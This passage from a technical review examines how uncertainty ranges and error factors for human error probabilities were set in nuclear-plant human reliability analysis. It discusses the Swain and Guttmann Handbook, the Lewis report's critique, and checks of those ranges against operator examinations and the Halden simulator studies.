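Swain and Guttmann then widened the bounds further. They argue that plant work is more varied and less routine than factory work, and that an analyst often doesn't know the plant, its administrative practices or the performance shaping factors that apply. They chose limits that they "feel confident include the true HEPs" and did not derive them from a calculation.

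Differences between people contribute little to an EF of 10, which would still be 9 without them. Wechsler's and Rook's data therefore have almost no influence on the widest ranges.

Under the general guidelines in the October 1980 draft of the Handbook, the analyst divides the nominal HEP by one factor to get the lower bound and multiplies it by another to get the upper bound. The last column of the table below gives the EF of a lognormal with the same bounds.

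| Task or HEP | Lower bound | Upper bound | EF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEP below .001 | ÷ 10 | × 10 | 10 |
| HEP from .001 to .01 | ÷ 3 | × 3 | 3 |
| HEP above .01 | ÷ 5 | × 2 to × 5 | 3.2 to 5 |
| Routine, static step-by-step work such as calibration, HEP above .001 | ÷ 3 to ÷ 5 | × 3 to × 5 | 3 to 5 |
| The same work, HEP below .001 | ÷ 10 | × 10 | 10 |
| Step-by-step work in non-routine circumstances that could shut down the turbine or reactor | ÷ 5 | × 10 | 7.1 |
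| Work that requires continual responses to changing indications, under routine conditions, such as raising or lowering power | ÷ 10 | × 10 | 10 |
| Work under severe stress, such as a large loss-of-coolant accident | .03 | .75 | 5 |

Swain and Guttmann assign a factor of 10 to HEPs below .001 because they consider rare events more uncertain. They give the narrowest ranges to HEPs between .001 and .01, which generally belong to routine work governed by rules. HEPs above .01 are uncommon and arise where conditions encourage error, so Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to consider each one separately. The guidelines apply to experienced staff, and anyone with better information about a task is supposed to use it instead.

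Under the first three rows, a small reduction in the nominal HEP can, oddly, almost double the number of errors the analyst should expect. An HEP of .001 has an EF of 3 and an upper bound of .003. If the analyst decides that the task is slightly safer and lowers the HEP to .0009, the EF becomes 10 and the upper bound rises to .009. If the nominal value is the median of a lognormal distribution, the mean rises from .00125 to .0024.

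The rows can also conflict. A nominal HEP of .003 for an operator raising power has an EF of 3 based on its size and an EF of 10 based on the task. The task seems the better guide here, since an operator who must respond to changing indications can go wrong in more ways than one following a calibration procedure.

Unlike the other ranges, the range for severe stress has fixed bounds, .03 and .75. Swain and Guttmann think extreme stress outweighs most other conditions, so the nominal HEP for calm work is no longer a useful starting point. The evidence came from outside nuclear power. For the Reactor Safety Study, the analysts had used a study of American bomber crews in in-flight emergencies, who failed to improve the situation or made it worse in 16% of their critical actions. They also used an experiment in which the Army led recruits to believe mortar shells were falling closer and closer,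 and as many as a third of the new recruits fled. From these results the analysts estimated an average error rate of .2 to .3 in a severe accident. The range allows for operators who do much better than the bomber crews and others who do much worse than the recruits.

For milder stress, the Handbook uses multipliers, as it does for other performance shaping factors. Moderately high stress doubles the HEP and both bounds for step-by-step tasks and multiplies them by five for tasks that require continual responses. Swain and Guttmann found no objective data for these multipliers and chose them by judgement. The multipliers leave the EF unchanged, so the range doesn't include the uncertainty in the multipliers. If a multiplier had an EF of 2, an EF of 3 for the HEP should rise to about 3.7.

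### One range in detail

The Handbook's entry for a checker who overlooks someone else's error is an example of this judgement. The nominal value, .10, comes from the Reactor Safety Study, and Swain and Guttmann found no data that justified changing it. Nobody had measured how often checkers fail in nuclear plants. The nearest evidence came from industrial inspectors, who missed between 10% and 70% of defects, depending on the conditions.

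The nominal .10 therefore matches the error rate of the best inspectors. Swain and Guttmann defend it by arguing that plant checkers are usually less passive than assembly-line inspectors and know better what they are looking for. Their range of .05 to .5 excludes the worst inspectors. When the checker has no written list, they double the nominal value to .20 and raise the upper bound to .9, because oversights are especially likely without one. For an unusual, one-off check, they halve the nominal value to .05 and narrow the range to .01 to .10, assuming the checker will be more alert.

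These adjustments are sensible, but other informed people could have made different ones. Swain and Guttmann estimate that workers who must tick off each step as they finish it fail to do so half the time, with a range of .1 to .9. Some of the Handbook's reviewers thought this was too optimistic. The EF for .1 to .9 is 3, about the same as for .001 to .01, although the range covers four fifths of all possible values. An EF measures ratios, so it is a poor measure of how much is known when the HEP is close to one.

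### Lopsided ranges and the floor

Many of the Handbook's ranges are lopsided, including the one for mating a connector. Swain and Guttmann write that the upper bound may be farther from the estimate than the lower bound because of differences between people and what they know about the task, and that for other tasks the lower bound might be farther.

The entries for spoken instructions all have an EF of 3.2, because the upper bound is always ten times the lower. An operator who is told to do one thing and doesn't write it down has a .001 chance of forgetting it, with a range of .0005 to .005. The entry is .003 (.001 to .01) for two items, .01 (.005 to .05) for three, .03 (.01 to .1) for four and .1 (.05 to .5) for five. Nominal values that begin with a 1 are twice the lower bound and a fifth of the upper, while those that begin with a 3 are close to the geometric middle of the range.

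Values that begin with a 5 are nearer the top of their ranges. The chance that a maintenance worker fails to restore an untagged valve is .05 (.01 to .1), and a lognormal fitted to those bounds has a median of .032, so the nominal value is at about the 74th percentile. Nearly all the entries of .1 or less in the Handbook's chapters on procedures and checking fit this pattern. Their lopsided ranges seem to result as much from the use of round numbers as from the nature of the tasks. The pattern also means the general guidelines did not generate these entries, since under the guidelines an HEP of .01 would have a range of .0033 to .03.

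High HEPs need a different rule, because multiplying .9 by 2 gives an impossible probability. In a table on operators who scan meters for abnormal readings, Swain and Guttmann divide an HEP below .5 by 5 to get the lower bound and multiply it by 2 to get the upper bound. Above .5, they apply the same two factors to the chance of success. An HEP of .9 means a .1 chance of success. Doubling that chance to .2 gives a lower bound of .8 for the HEP, and dividing it by 5, to .02, gives an upper bound of .98. No upper bound in the Handbook may exceed .999.

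The Handbook allows no lower bound below .00005. This floor comes from the same kind of weapons production data that Rook had studied. The smallest HEP in those records was .00003, for very small acts such as leaving one component off a circuit board in a well-designed assembly process. The acts in the Handbook are larger, so Swain and Guttmann set the floor a little higher. It affects any HEP below .0005. For an HEP of .0001, the guideline would give a range of .00001 to .001, but the floor raises the lower bound to .00005. This narrows the range from 100-fold to 20-fold and lowers the EF from 10 to 4.5. Taken literally, the rule makes analysts more certain about the rarest errors, for which they have the least evidence.

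### Later methods and databases

ASEP draws on the Handbook more directly than the other methods that followed it. Swain's *Accident Sequence Evaluation Program* (1987) presents ASEP as a shortened version of the Handbook's procedure, models and data for systems analysts who need HEPs for a PRA. A shortened method can be quicker to use, but shortening the Handbook adds no evidence about how wide its ranges should be.

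SPAR-H departed further, replacing the lognormal and its error factor with a beta distribution, whose values cannot exceed one. By 2006, HRA methods were normally expected to state an uncertainty range. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006) compares methods on a standard list of attributes that includes uncertainty bounds, cost, validation and reproducibility.

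The NRC also looked for ways to produce ranges without the Handbook's guidelines. After reports in 1982 and 1983 on how to use expert judgement, it sponsored a test of techniques in which experts estimate both the HEP and its bounds. These techniques make the judgement more explicit and let experts' estimates be compared, but the width of the range still comes from what the experts believe.

A database of counted errors could in principle replace belief as the basis for error factors. *Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR)*, by Reece, Gertman and colleagues, describes one that the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory built for the NRC. The 1990 edition holds 1,212 HEP records. If a source reports the number of errors and opportunities, the software calculates confidence bounds from them. If the source gives only an HEP and its bounds, the software calculates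 a number of errors and opportunities that would have produced them. It then averages records for similar tasks, keeping omissions separate from wrong actions, and errors that someone could have recovered separate from those where recovery was not considered.

Working backwards from an error factor (EF) to a count of errors shows roughly how much data the EF represents, though it can make an opinion look like an observation. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way of calculating an interval from a count, gives a 90% interval of about .0008 to .0077 for 3 errors in 1,000 opportunities. That is close to the Handbook's .003 (.001 to .01). A single error in 1,000 gives .00005 to .0047, a range with an EF of nearly 10. Considering only sampling uncertainty, an EF of 3 therefore corresponds to about three observed errors and an EF of 10 to about one.

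For the petty officers' 60 errors in 2,520 readings, the same method gives a range of about .019 to .029, an EF of only 1.2. Most of the width of the Handbook's range for meter reading therefore comes from applying the naval results to a control room.

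## What the ranges are supposed to cover

Analysts set most of the width of these ranges by judgement, so what a range covers depends on what they intended, which they did not always describe in the same way.

In the Reactor Safety Study, each range had to cover both real differences among 100 reactors and uncertainty from imprecise data. The NRC called this a "random variable" approach, in which a failure rate can take many values. It also allowed a Bayesian interpretation, in which the range describes the analyst's beliefs. Under that interpretation, the analyst calculates the system's failure probability for every possible set of failure rates, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more credible sets. The NRC adds that analysts may treat a range as a confidence in the data, but only within one of these two frameworks.

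The two readings have different implications for the plants. Suppose the upper bound for a pump is .01. If the range describes differences between plants, about five of the 100 plants have pumps worse than that. If all the pumps are alike and the range describes uncertainty about their shared failure probability, there is a 5% chance that every plant exceeds .01 and a 95% chance that none does. The expected number of plants above .01 is five in both cases, but a regulator would want to know which case applies.

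Swain and Guttmann describe the Handbook's bounds in three ways. They define the bounds as covering both variability and uncertainty about their own assessment. In their chapter on stress, the bounds are meant to include the middle 90% of individual differences in response to stress, which is variability alone. In their chapter on distributions, the bounds include "most of the range" due to individual differences and other unspecified sources. They say there that it is difficult to attach an exact probability statement to the bounds, though they intend them as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

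Bell and Swain make what looks like the broadest claim, that the bounds approximate the 5th to 95th percentiles of the HEPs expected under all possible scenarios for an action. They can't mean this literally, because the nominal values assume experienced staff and ordinary conditions. They also explain that the Handbook accounts for some of the variation by giving different HEPs for different conditions, and that the width of the bounds is meant to cover the rest. The two-source definition seems to describe the ranges best overall, since a range with an error factor (EF) of 10 is far wider than differences between people could justify.

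Because the bounds are judgements and not statistical confidence limits, they don't have the guarantee of a 90% confidence interval, whose method captures the true value in at least 90% of repeated samples if its assumptions hold. The only way to check them is to compare many such ranges with error rates observed later.

### One crew tonight, or every crew for years

Suppose an analyst thinks that the middle crew at a plant misreads a meter with a probability of .003. The crews differ from one another by an EF of 2, which is the Handbook's figure for variability among plant staff. The analyst may also be wrong about the middle crew, by an EF of 3. These EFs correspond to σ values of 0.42 and 0.67. If the two sources are independent and multiply, the squares of the σ values, .178 and .446, add up to .624, which gives a combined σ of 0.79 and an EF of about 3.7. Multiplying the two EFs would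 give 6, which is too wide because it assumes both that a bad crew is on duty and that the analyst has badly underestimated the plant.

The 90% range for whichever crew is on duty tonight is therefore .0008 to .011. The chance of an error on a single reading is the mean of this distribution, .0041, regardless of how much of the spread is variability and how much is ignorance.

The result is very different if the plant's many crews take 10,000 readings between them, because good and bad crews then average out. The analyst's ignorance remains, because an estimate that is three times too low for the plant is three times too low for every reading. The plant's average HEP has a median of .0033 and an EF of 3. The median is slightly above the middle crew's .003 because the worse crews raise the average. The analyst should expect between 11 and 98 errors, ignoring chance variation, which adds little.

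With only the overall EF of 3.7, someone could mistakenly treat all of it as variability or all of it as ignorance. Treating it all as variability gives an expected 41 errors and, from chance alone, a range of about 30 to 52. The actual total would fall in that range less than a third of the time. Treating it all as ignorance gives a range of 8 to 110, which is only a little too wide. If a source does not say how much of its range is variability, treating it all as ignorance is safer when the same plant faces the same demand repeatedly.

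Records also affect the two sources of spread differently. Suppose an analyst expected about 4 errors in the first 1,000 readings, and the records show 10. An analyst who kept the two sources apart should roughly double the estimate of the plant's average, from .0041 to about .008. An analyst who attributed the whole spread to differences between crews would have to call the result bad luck, with a probability of about 1%.

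### Errors outside the range

Each range applies to one kind of error in one task that the analyst has already listed. People may also do things nobody expected, such as closing a valve that the procedure never mentions. Swain and Guttmann call these extraneous acts the weak link in human reliability analysis. They say an analyst can identify only the most damaging ones and will often have to give them very broad ranges. According to Bell and Swain, analysts consider extraneous acts only occasionally. Both works exclude sabotage.

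The coverage can be narrow, as it is for written procedures. The Handbook gives a probability of .003 (.001 to .01) that a writer leaves out an intended item, but no figure for instructions the writer never thought of. Swain and Guttmann cite a review of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in which the reviewers judged only 7 of 15 relevant procedures adequate. The loss-of-coolant procedure had no instructions for what operators should do if emergency injection had started automatically. The Handbook also gives no probability that control room staff will fail to use their written procedures in abnormal conditions, noting only "no basis for estimate".

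The analyst may also be wrong about how people do the work. At one assembly plant, the rules required an inspector to look up the correct torque and then watch the assembler apply it. In practice the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be, and the assembler tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter on the wrench. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a proper check would catch 90% of wrong settings, so an analyst who assumed the inspector followed the rules would underestimate the chance of a wrong setting by a factor of 10. If the assembler's HEP is .003 and the checker's is .10, each with an EF of 3, the product is .0003 with an upper bound of .0014. Even if both HEPs are correct, the real probability is .003, more than twice that bound, because the proper check never takes place.

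Misjudging dependence can distort an estimate more. If the operator who has to reopen two valves makes independent lapses, and each HEP has an EF of 3, the joint probability is nine in a million, with an upper bound of about 43 in a million. With high dependence, the joint probability is 1,500 in a million, 35 times that bound.

Finally, two analysts may reach different answers for the same task. In a thesis on how practitioners make these decisions, Kohlhepp (2005) identified thirteen areas where quantifying an HEP requires judgement, including the choice of method, the level of stress, the time available, the credit for recovery and the dependence between steps. One such judgement can move an estimate out of its range. For an operator responding to changing indications, an analyst who thinks stress is normal might estimate an HEP of .003, with an upper bound of .009. A colleague who rates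 the stress as moderately high would multiply by five, as the Handbook recommends, and get .015. Neither range allows for the analyst having misjudged the stress.

The choice of method adds to the variation. In 2006, NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* compared ten methods and tools and described a lack of consistency among practitioners. It attributed differences in results to the methods' assumptions and approximations. The ranges from a single method will not show these differences.

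### The Lewis report and the replies

The argument over what the ranges left out began before the Handbook appeared. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven people, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the Reactor Safety Study. They included critics of the study, defenders of it and people who had taken no part in the debate. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were too narrow, in general "greatly understated", but could not say by how much.

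Lewis and colleagues blamed a lack of data, the difficulty of putting numbers on failures with a common cause, and questionable statistics. Their main example was the chance that three adjacent control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. The chance of one rod failing was .0001, so if the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing was .0001 cubed, or one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred also made the other two rods fail, the chance was one in a million. The study treated these as the lower and upper bounds and took the middle on a logarithmic scale, one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the lower bound was absurdly low and saw no reason why the truth should lie halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. A normal distribution with the same bounds would have had a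 middle value 500 times higher.

The study used the same arithmetic for the operator who might forget both test valves, taking .001 as the middle of .0001 and .01. The ordinary midpoint, .005, is five times higher. This gap is smaller than in the earlier case because the bounds are closer together.

Some later evidence on the control rods came from a German reactor, where staff found the shutdown system inoperable during a test. From one such failure in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues calculated that a shutdown system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. The estimate could still be right, because a 90% interval based on a single failure runs from a twentieth of the observed rate to nearly five times it. An interval that wide also shows how little evidence there was for a narrow range.

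They also objected that the study examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating the uncertainty this added. In one class of accident, an automatic pump trip at one of the two reactors cut the calculated chance of a core melt by a factor of 10. Many of the others had no such device in 1975. A tenfold difference between plants would lie outside any range with an EF of 3.

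Despite their other objections, Lewis and colleagues accepted subjective probabilities from experienced people, comparing them to racetrack odds, which agree remarkably well with the results over the long run. They also thought that fitting a lognormal to the study's data was unlikely to cause errors larger than a factor of two, or at most three. Errors of that size are tolerable in a study meant to be accurate to a factor of ten. They matter more for a single HEP with an EF of 3, because a factor of three is the full distance from the median to either bound.

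Some of the omissions made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant had illustrated. Lewis and colleagues considered this a major source of pessimism in the study, so they would not say whether its risk estimates were too high or too low overall.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, compared its own reviews with the Lewis report and concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could be at most 4 times too low. It agreed that the bounds were too narrow, by an estimated factor of 13. If this factor applies to the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, a range of 10 to 1 should have been 130 to 1, and its error factor would rise from 3.2 to 11.4.

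*WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (*Nuclear Technology*, 1981) reported a milder conclusion from an EPRI report, that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". The industry therefore disputed how much too narrow the bounds were and whether the estimated risk was too high, but it did not defend the bounds as published. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought that Rasmussen, who had directed the study, agreed that it had understated the uncertainty. The NRC's commissioners went further, saying that they did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, as quoted by WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

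### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

In later guidance on PRA, the NRC divides state-of-knowledge uncertainty into three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, assuming the model is right. Model uncertainty arises when there is more than one reasonable way to represent something and experts disagree on which is best. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out, whether the analysts left it out knowingly or never thought of it.

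Analysts can put distributions on parameters and carry them through the calculation. For model uncertainty, they usually repeat the calculation with other assumptions and see how much the answer changes. Completeness is the hardest to handle, because analysts can't put a distribution on something nobody has thought of. Bartel writes that General Electric's first attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster, in the 1950s, failed partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure. Lewis and colleagues considered a complete set of event trees and fault trees impossible in principle, so they asked for reasonable assurance that the missing contributions are small.

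Sorted this way, the range around a Handbook HEP covers variability and parameter uncertainty, and little else:

| Source of doubt | Kind | Inside the HEP's range? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | Variability | Yes |
| Conditions the analyst has not specified | Variability | Yes, in part |
| Error in the nominal value | Parameter | Yes |
| Choice of HRA method | Model | No |
| How the analyst divides up the task | Model | No |
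| Dependence between errors | Model | No |
| Errors that nobody listed | Completeness | No |

Model uncertainty can be included if the analyst is willing to say how probable each model is. The overall probability is the average of the models' answers, weighted by those probabilities. Lewis and colleagues accepted this formula but objected to how the study had replaced a full set of models with two extreme ones. In the example of the two valves, suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the lapses are independent and gives high dependence a 10% chance. The average is .9 × .000009 + .1 × .0015, or about .00016. This is 18 times the figure for independent lapses, and almost all of it comes from the model the analyst thinks is probably wrong. A range around the .000009 alone would leave out that model's contribution.

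NRC staff developed ATHEANA to represent the behaviour seen in real accidents and near misses. It addresses some of these gaps by asking experts for a whole distribution. *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees* (Jain, 2004) outlines the procedure. Analysts first search for unsafe actions and the contexts that would make them likely, then assemble people who know the plant and the work, including trainers, operations staff and risk analysts. A facilitator asks them for experience and information that bear on the chance of failure, not just for their opinion of the probability. The group discusses the evidence and, with the facilitator's help, agrees on a probability distribution.

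One advantage of this over a table of error factors is that the width of the range comes from evidence about a particular action in a particular context, so two actions with the same central HEP can have very different ranges. Under the Handbook's guidelines, a nominal HEP of .0005 normally gets an EF of 10 whether the analyst knows the plant well or has never visited it. Before giving any numbers, the group can also discuss how the crew really does a check or whether the same person does both steps, facts that are assumed in the Handbook's ranges.

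The distribution still depends on the earlier search, because the experts estimate only the actions and contexts it found. The range they agree on can also hide how much they first disagreed. Suppose one expert puts the HEP at .001 and another at .1, and after discussion they settle on .01 with an EF of 3. Their range, .0033 to .03, contains neither original estimate. Unless new evidence changed their minds, the range should be much wider. A lognormal with the original estimates as its 5th and 95th percentiles has an EF of 10.

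## Whether observed errors fall inside the ranges

Ranges can be tested by their coverage, which is the share of them that contain the true value. If analysts' 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten contain the true HEP. But nobody can observe a true HEP directly. People can only count errors, and a task with an HEP near .003 produces few of them.

Suppose an analyst gives an HEP of .003 (.001 to .009) for misreading a meter, and an operator then reads one meter correctly. The probability of that success is .999 if the HEP is at the lower bound and .991 if it is at the upper bound, so it barely favours one over the other. Even 1,000 readings are a weak test of the range, because the analyst should expect anywhere from 0 to 10 errors, with a probability of about 95%, after allowing for both the lognormal and chance variation. Eleven errors would cast doubt on the range, but zero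 errors would not, since they have a probability of about 10%.

Researchers therefore pool tasks and compare the sum of the HEPs, which is the expected number of errors, with the number observed. For 4,000 tasks with an average HEP of .01, the expected number is 40, give or take about 6, so a general bias of a factor of two would be obvious. But pooling doesn't test the widths of the ranges, because overestimates cancel underestimates. If every task has a true HEP of .01, and an analyst gives half of them .001 and the other half .019, the total is right even though half the estimates are ten times too low.

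To test the widths of the ranges, a researcher scores each task separately, using the analyst's whole distribution to calculate the probability of an error count at least as high as the one observed. If the ranges have the right width, very low and very high probabilities turn up about as often as chance predicts, and if the ranges are too narrow, they turn up more often. This test requires many tasks with many opportunities for error in each, and simulators seldom provide both. Most tests in HRA instead compare a single estimated value with an observed error rate. The differences between the two can be used to work out how wide the ranges needed to be.

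### 4,071 examination tasks

American reactor operators requalify partly by handling simulated accidents while an examiner watches. The examiner chooses the critical tasks in advance and marks each one as passed or failed, so the records show both the errors and the opportunities for error. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, a 1995 report for the NRC by Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, used examinations held between February 1991 and December 1992. Operators attempted 4,071 critical tasks and failed 45, a rate of .011.

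Forty-five failures were too few to give a separate error rate for each kind of task, so the researchers compared the failures with estimates from ASEP, the shortened version of THERP. Four licensing examiners, guided by one HRA analyst, reviewed a random sample of 162 tasks and all 45 failures. They divided each task into steps, such as noticing an alarm and carrying out the response, and took an HEP for each step from ASEP's tables.

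Scaled up from the sample, ASEP's estimates implied 89.4 failures, with a standard deviation of 9.2. The observed 45 is almost five standard deviations lower. ASEP's estimates were therefore too high by a factor of two on average, and the uncertainty from sampling allows for anything from 1.2 to 4. Swain had meant ASEP to err in this direction. The overestimate was concentrated in the tasks that ASEP rated as most error-prone:

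| ASEP's estimated HEP | Tasks, scaled up from the sample | Expected failures | Observed failures | Expected ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .0001 to .0219 | 2,789 | 29.9 | 25 | 1.2 |
| .0220 to .0423 | 854 | 27.2 | 16 | 1.7 |
| .0492 to .188 | 427 | 32.4 | 4 | 8.1 |

In the last group the average estimate was .076 and the observed rate was .0094. A range with an EF of 5, the smallest ASEP gives any of its inputs, would extend down only to .015, so the average miss in this group was larger than the range allows. But the observed rate is based on only four failures, and a 90% interval puts the overestimate between about 3.5 and 24 times.

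Part of this pattern would appear even if the examiners had no tendency to choose high numbers. If 100 tasks all have an HEP of .01 and their estimates scatter between .002 and .05, sorting the tasks by estimate puts overestimated ones in the top group. The observed rates in the three groups were .009, .019 and .009, which suggests that ASEP's estimates had only a weak connection with real difficulty. There was some connection, because when Gore and colleagues ranked the estimates for passed and failed tasks together, the failed tasks tended to rank higher, and chance alone would produce a difference this clear only about 1.5% of the time.

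The overestimate may also be larger than a factor of two. The sum of HEPs predicts the number of errors only if the HEPs are means, and ASEP's table for diagnosis gives medians. If the values for actions are medians too, with an EF of 5, the means are 1.6 times as high. The expected number of failures then rises to about 144, and the overestimate to a factor of 3.2.

The result applies to examinations. The researchers had reports from only about half of the scheduled examinations, and they assessed operators individually, while a PRA usually needs the probability that a whole crew fails. Candidates also expect trouble, which may help them, but an operator in a real accident may have more time to correct a mistake than a candidate whose examiner is waiting to mark the task. Gore and colleagues could not measure either effect.

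### Diagnosis in French simulators

The Handbook's estimates have been close to observed error rates in some comparisons. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998), a review by specialists from member countries, describes a 1984 American simulator study in which the observed HEPs for critical actions after diagnosis were within a factor of 2 of the Handbook's. They would therefore fall inside a range with an EF of 3.

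The French utility EdF measured how long crews took to diagnose simulated accidents. The results fell within the Handbook's ranges for the chance that a crew has not reached a diagnosis after a given time, and were mostly close to its nominal curve. In the Handbook, that chance is .1 at 10 minutes and .01 at 20 minutes. The fastest of EdF's curves reaches the same values at 9 and 21 minutes.

However, all of the published French times were under 25 minutes, and the two sets of numbers diverge beyond that point. The Handbook's nominal curve falls to .0001 at 60 minutes, with an EF of 30, so its upper bound is .003. EdF's fastest curve levels off at .005 because the utility assumed that some risk of failure would remain however long the crew had. That value is a judgement, not an observation, but a competent group with good data chose it even though it lies outside one of the widest ranges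 in the Handbook.

Accidents also differ in how hard they are to diagnose. EdF's slowest curve gives a .1 chance of failure at 30 minutes, 100 times the Handbook's nominal .001. The Handbook uses one curve for all accidents that begin with a single abnormal event and adds ten minutes for each further event. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, nobody had verified the study behind the ten-minute rule, and the Handbook has no clear guidance on what counts as a further event.

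Some of the Handbook's recovery credit also looks optimistic. In a 1984 study of simulated accidents, crews made 19 errors in identifying the state of the plant and corrected none of them. If they had a 15% chance of correcting each one, the chance of correcting at least one would have been about 95%. They corrected about half of their errors in carrying out actions.

The Handbook's worked examples treat an alarm as an independent safeguard against a failed diagnosis. The review recommends assuming at least low dependence, because people who have settled on a wrong explanation tend to explain away evidence against it. Under the Handbook's formula, low dependence puts the chance of missing the alarm at .05 or more. This is far below the failure rate of at least .85 that the 19 uncorrected errors suggest, though some errors in the study may not have had an alarm to expose them.

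### Fourteen crews at Halden

The largest test of HRA methods used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, describes how fourteen licensed crews dealt with an easy and a difficult version of each of two accidents. In one accident, a tube in a steam generator breaks, and reactor coolant leaks into the steam system. In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply. Without knowing how the crews had performed, thirteen teams from ten countries used their own HRA methods to estimate the chance that a crew would fail at each of 15 points in these accidents.

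There were too few crews to test any but the high estimates. If 14 crews all succeed, the 90% range for the HEP runs from .0001 to .13, so estimates a thousand times apart can both be consistent with the result. If 7 out of 10 fail, the upper bound is only about twice the lower one. For the easier events, nearly all of the teams' estimates fell within the observed ranges, but those ranges were so wide that this only weakly supports the estimates.

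The teams' estimates were poor for the hardest events. In the difficult version of the tube rupture, the radiation indications that normally reveal the leak had failed, and half of the crews did not identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time. Many teams' estimates for this event were too low. Every crew failed at another point in the same accident, where one team using ASEP had estimated the chance of failure at .025.

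Widening that estimate in the usual way would not have accounted for the failures. With an EF of 10, the upper bound is .25, and if that were the true chance of failure, the probability of even seven crews in a row failing would be less than one in 10,000. The mistake was in the model, which left out diagnosis because the team assumed that crews following the emergency procedures had already understood the accident. The model covered only the chance of carrying out the steps wrongly.

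For two other events, the same team's estimates were lower than the observed rates but might still have been right. It estimated .004 for an event that 1 of 14 crews failed and .025 for one that 2 of 14 failed. If those estimates were correct, the chance of at least that many failures would be about 5% in each case. With so few crews, we can't tell a poor estimate from bad luck, even when the observed rate is 18 times the estimate, as in the first event.

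Some estimates were too high. In the difficult version of the other accident, two of the three water level indications had failed, and 7 of 10 crews were late in starting an emergency cooling method, but all seven started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most teams had used the Handbook's dependence model. Under high dependence, the chance of a second failure is .5, so the probability of seven successes in a row would have been less than 1%. According to NRC, new information about the state of the plant can help a crew recover, and the dependence model does not account for this.

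No method's estimates were consistently high or low, so no team could have corrected its results by multiplying them by a constant. Some teams' estimates for very easy and very hard events differed by less than a factor of 10. This narrow range helps to reconcile the Halden results with those of Gore and colleagues. In the examinations, nearly everyone passed even the tasks rated as difficult under ASEP, while at Halden, crews failed in the difficult scenarios at points where ASEP's estimates were low. In both cases, the estimates were too weakly related to the tasks' actual difficulty.

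The Halden comparison used each team's mean HEP, not its range, so it does not show how often observed error rates fell inside any method's ranges. The estimates were furthest off where failures were common, which is also where a crew's failures matter most to an accident's outcome.

### How far analysts differ

If two competent analysts give the same task HEPs that differ by a factor of 30, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of more than 5. The spread between analysts therefore gives a lower bound on their errors, and researchers can measure it without observing anyone perform the task.

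The Halden teams all received the same detailed descriptions of the accidents and strict definitions of failure. Even so, after NRC set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the rest spanned about one order of magnitude for the loss of water supply and up to two for the tube rupture. If 13 values come from a bell curve, the second highest and second lowest are on average about 2.3 standard deviations apart. A spread of one order of magnitude then corresponds to a σ of 1.0 and an error factor (EF) of about 5, and a spread of two orders to a σ of 2.0 and an EF of about 25. The usual EFs of 3 to 10 would be too small to cover a spread of two orders, even if the average of all the teams were exactly right.

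Differences in method account for some of this spread, but the Halden study could not show how much. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up on an American plant's simulator, designed so that several teams would apply the same method. Differences between those teams come from the analysts, not the choice of method.

In a trial run, Gore and colleagues had two examiners independently apply ASEP to the same five tasks, and their estimates differed by between 10% and a factor of 4. After the HRA analyst reviewed the examiners' work and chose the table entries for both of them, the differences shrank to between 8% and 40%. The researchers took this as evidence of consistency. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because having one person choose the entries reduces disagreement even if that person chooses badly.

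In the 1980s the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, ran benchmark exercises in which teams of analysts worked on the same problem. From the results, which Poucet published in 1988, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concludes that Swain and Guttmann underestimated the uncertainty from incomplete analysis and from differences between analysts, both of which their ranges were meant to cover. The agency thinks the simulator studies support the ranges better for differences between people and for the lack of plant-specific data.

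*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a later review, attributes much of the disagreement to unclear guidance, which leaves analysts to decide for themselves how deeply to study a scenario. The ASEP team's work at Halden is consistent with this. When the team analysed the second accident, it used the same method but had already seen the results for the first. This time it did include diagnosis, and it identified many of the difficulties that the crews actually had.

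NRC staff have since cited the lack of data as a reason for developing new methods. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty HRA methods worldwide and write that many had no strong basis in data. They say the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. Their database sorts published error rates and simulator results into 27 tables, including one on how often people recover from errors and one on dependence between actions.

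### Differences between crews in simulators

The Handbook's ranges also cover real differences between crews, but counts of simulator failures usually can't show how large these differences are. At Halden each crew met each event once. Suppose half of the crews fail an event. Every crew might have an HEP of .5, or half of them might be certain to fail and the other half certain to succeed. Both situations produce the same results, because each crew has only one pass or fail. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run each crew through similar events several times and see whether the same crews kept failing.

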